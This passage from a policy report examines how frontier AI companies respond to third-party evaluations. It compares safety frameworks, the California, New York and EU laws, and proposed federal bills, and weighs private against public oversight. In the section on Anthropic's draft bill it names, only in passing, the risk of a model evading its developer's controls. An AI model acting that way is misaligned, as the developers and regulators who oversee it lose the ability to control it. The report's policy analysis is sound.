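An assessment may achieve little if the company can ignore it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence of how companies respond to evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

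Most of these findings did not call for a response. The authors classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the authors' preset criteria for significant risk. The authors then looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard or model change, that the company had publicly attributed to the finding.

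They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

The study cannot show how many problems companies left unfixed, because a company may fix a weakness quietly or without crediting the evaluator, and the study would count either as no response. But even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 significant findings with no recorded fix, 77 would remain unfixed, or 43% of the total. The study also covered only published reports, so it could not count findings that a company had kept an evaluator from publishing.

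One recommendation is to set up formal arrangements for access, response, repair and follow-up in AI, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. In aviation, for example, when the US National Transportation Safety Board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. AI companies under a similar duty could still reject findings, but the public would know which ones and why.

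### What companies have promised

Assessors also need a standard to check a company against, and the obvious one is its own safety framework. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew the criteria from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and published a quotation and their reasoning for each score.

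Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

How much they could gain this way depends on the subject. In risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, the median score was 20% and the best available practices added up to 75%. Companies can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any new science, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis and evaluation, the best practices added up to only 39%, probably because the methods are still immature.

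Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This gap matters most for abilities nobody has tested for. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an auditor could rarely find that a company had broken such a promise.

Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, so a company with a thin framework may be more careful than its score suggests, and one with a detailed framework may not follow it. They also scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. The scores are now dated, since Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) goes beyond the frameworks by surveying companies about whistleblowing, external testing and internal use.

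### The law in California, New York and the European Union

Some of these promises now have legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Lawfare, SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 left out the audits and the shutdown requirement.

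New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, went further than California's SB 53. It required companies to avoid releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

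The EU AI Act places duties on developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter sets out the details.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Largely the same companies | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
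| What it demands when a risk cannot be measured | The company follows its own published framework | The company follows its own published framework | The company must still assess and reduce the risk. Under the Code, it leaves a safety margin for uncertainty and does not proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
| What companies must report | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Serious incidents within 72 hours | A framework and a report on each model, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
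| How the authorities enforce it | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | The European Commission can demand information, restrict or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California and the Code differ most on uncertain risks. In California, a company that cannot rule out a dangerous ability has to do whatever it promised in its framework. If it promised only to consider further safeguards, it can release the model after considering them. Under the Code, developers are expected to allow for the possibility that weak elicitation has hidden an ability, which moves some of the burden of proof onto them. But each developer still proposes an acceptable level of risk, and the Commission has to be able to judge whether that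 level is reasonable.

The penalties differ just as much. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

California can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines may encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks that commit them to less. The state could reduce this incentive by requiring more detail.

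SB 53 covers risks from internal use, which matters because the summer 2026 incidents happened before release. The EU Act applies to models that a company places on the market, so a research prototype that never leaves the company may fall outside it. SB 53 also protects safety employees who report serious dangers to managers, the attorney general or federal authorities. Employees who talk to an outside evaluator cannot count on the same protection, because SB 53 does not list evaluators among those recipients.

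Elsewhere the legal basis is often weaker. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to August 31, 2026. Most had set up institutions to govern AI, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

SB 53 follows the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended after the veto. Companies know most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design safety practices and disclose the evidence. Government bodies can then check it. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes the law as a way to generate evidence through transparency.

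A year later, Singer led a Carnegie Endowment study of how to make the approach work. Ziosi and co-authors (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, identify three early choices that will shape the law's effect:

- which companies have to comply
- how detailed their frameworks must be
- how officials sort through the incident reports they receive

More detailed frameworks are easier to enforce but may lock in practices that soon become outdated. Officials may miss serious incidents if the state asks for reports of every minor one, but they will learn nothing from near misses if it asks only for reports of disasters.

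Ziosi and co-authors see California's SB 53 as a first step. They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have already followed California's approach, so mistakes in carrying it out could spread.

Oversight still relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. SB 53 does not require outside audits, so officials mostly see what companies choose to write down. Even an honest company's report will leave out any danger the company has overlooked.

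### Who may stop a model when the tests are inconclusive

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. In December 2026, Congress had three main proposals that would let the federal government block a release, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who may stop it | Likely result when tests are inconclusive |
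|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The developer can release the model unless the regulator finds it dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | A new regulator, by withholding approval | The model stays unreleased until the regulator approves it |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | The Secretary decides whether the model meets government standards and whether the danger is acceptable |

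The last column is an inference from how each proposal works, and the proposals' final wording could change it. MONITOR puts the clearest burden on the developer, because a model needs approval before release. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator with only ambiguous results would have little basis for acting. An earlier version, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), also aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

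Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest. It covers internal use as well as public release and would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. AISI estimates that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months.

The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. These powers would help after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but much less when a danger is only suspected, as with Astra in August.

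A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would set a higher standard for government intervention. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An inconclusive test would rarely be enough to show such a risk.

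Anthropic called its proposals sensible policies that it had advocated since June. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. A narrow power protects developers from officials who would block models on weak grounds, but it leaves the decision with the developer in the cases where outside judgement would be most useful.

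### Broad principles or detailed rules

Lawmakers also have to decide how specific developers' legal duties should be. They might require developers to cut off internet access during every cyber evaluation. An inspector can easily check compliance with a detailed rule like this, but a developer could obey it and still cause harm in some other way. Lawmakers might instead require developers to keep evaluations from harming outsiders. This broader principle covers every kind of harm, but the developer and the inspector may disagree about what it requires.

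Rules about measurement go out of date fastest. If a 2025 law had required developers to test models on Cybench, developers could have kept complying after Opus 4.6 saturated it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a related problem in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, whose most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods nobody has developed yet.

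Principles work better than detailed rules for dangers that nobody can measure, but they require a regulator with the skill and authority to reject a bad argument. Otherwise a company can call almost anything reasonable. Lawmakers can therefore write detailed rules for areas where good practice is well understood, such as incident reporting deadlines or the security of model weights. For abilities that tests cannot measure, they can require companies to argue in writing that the risk is acceptable and let a regulator reject the argument.

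Someone also needs the power to update the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that an earlier version would have let the attorney general write new rules, while the final law has the state's Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature. ARI criticises SB 53 for this and wants federal agencies to be able to set and enforce standards.

### Triggers based on computing or capability

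A law must also specify when its duties begin. California and the EU base this mainly on the amount of computing used to train a model. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply, and officials do not need to test the model's abilities.

But training compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls threefold every year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in two years, well below California's threshold. After three years it would take about 7.4 × 10²⁴, which is also below the EU's threshold. A threshold based on training compute may also miss abilities that a model gains after training.

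A capability trigger bases legal duties on a model's dangerous capabilities, however the developer produced them. But if the tests are saturated, neither the company nor the regulator can be sure that the duties apply.

Lawmakers can use computing or revenue to determine who has to assess and report, and evidence of capability to determine which safeguards the company needs. The EU already allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold. When evidence is inconclusive, a law could also treat a model above the threshold as having a given capability until the developer rules it out.

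### The case for private governance

Companies, industry groups and private auditors already handle much of the governance of AI. Supporters of private governance argue that these groups should continue to do so, because they have more expertise than governments and can change a standard within weeks. A company can also apply the same standard in every country where it works, while each government can enforce only its own laws.

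A government can supervise private governance by setting the goals and licensing independent verification organisations to check the companies. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* includes such organisations, and both FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on them. Verifiers could specialise and pay higher salaries than a government agency, which would help with a shortage of skilled evaluators.

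The main objection is that companies would choose who checks them. Suppose three verifiers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. A company that can keep asking until one approves has a 27% chance of approval (1 − 0.9³). Competition for clients could also make verifiers more lenient. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator might still hope for a contract next year. A regulator could avoid much of this by assigning verifiers to companies and collecting the fees itself.

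The experts also move between the two sides. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Such moves are reasonable in a small field, but they make it harder to find assessors without ties to the companies.

Voluntary arrangements also bind only the companies that accept them, and only while they continue to do so. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff similarly welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law to require them everywhere.

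Public regulators can fail as well. They may lack staff, act too slowly or come to depend on the companies for information. A government that can block models could also use that power for political reasons. These problems are arguments for allowing appeals, publishing the reasons for decisions and paying evaluators well. They are weaker arguments for leaving the final decision to the company, because people who never agreed to bear a model's risks have no say in the company's decision.
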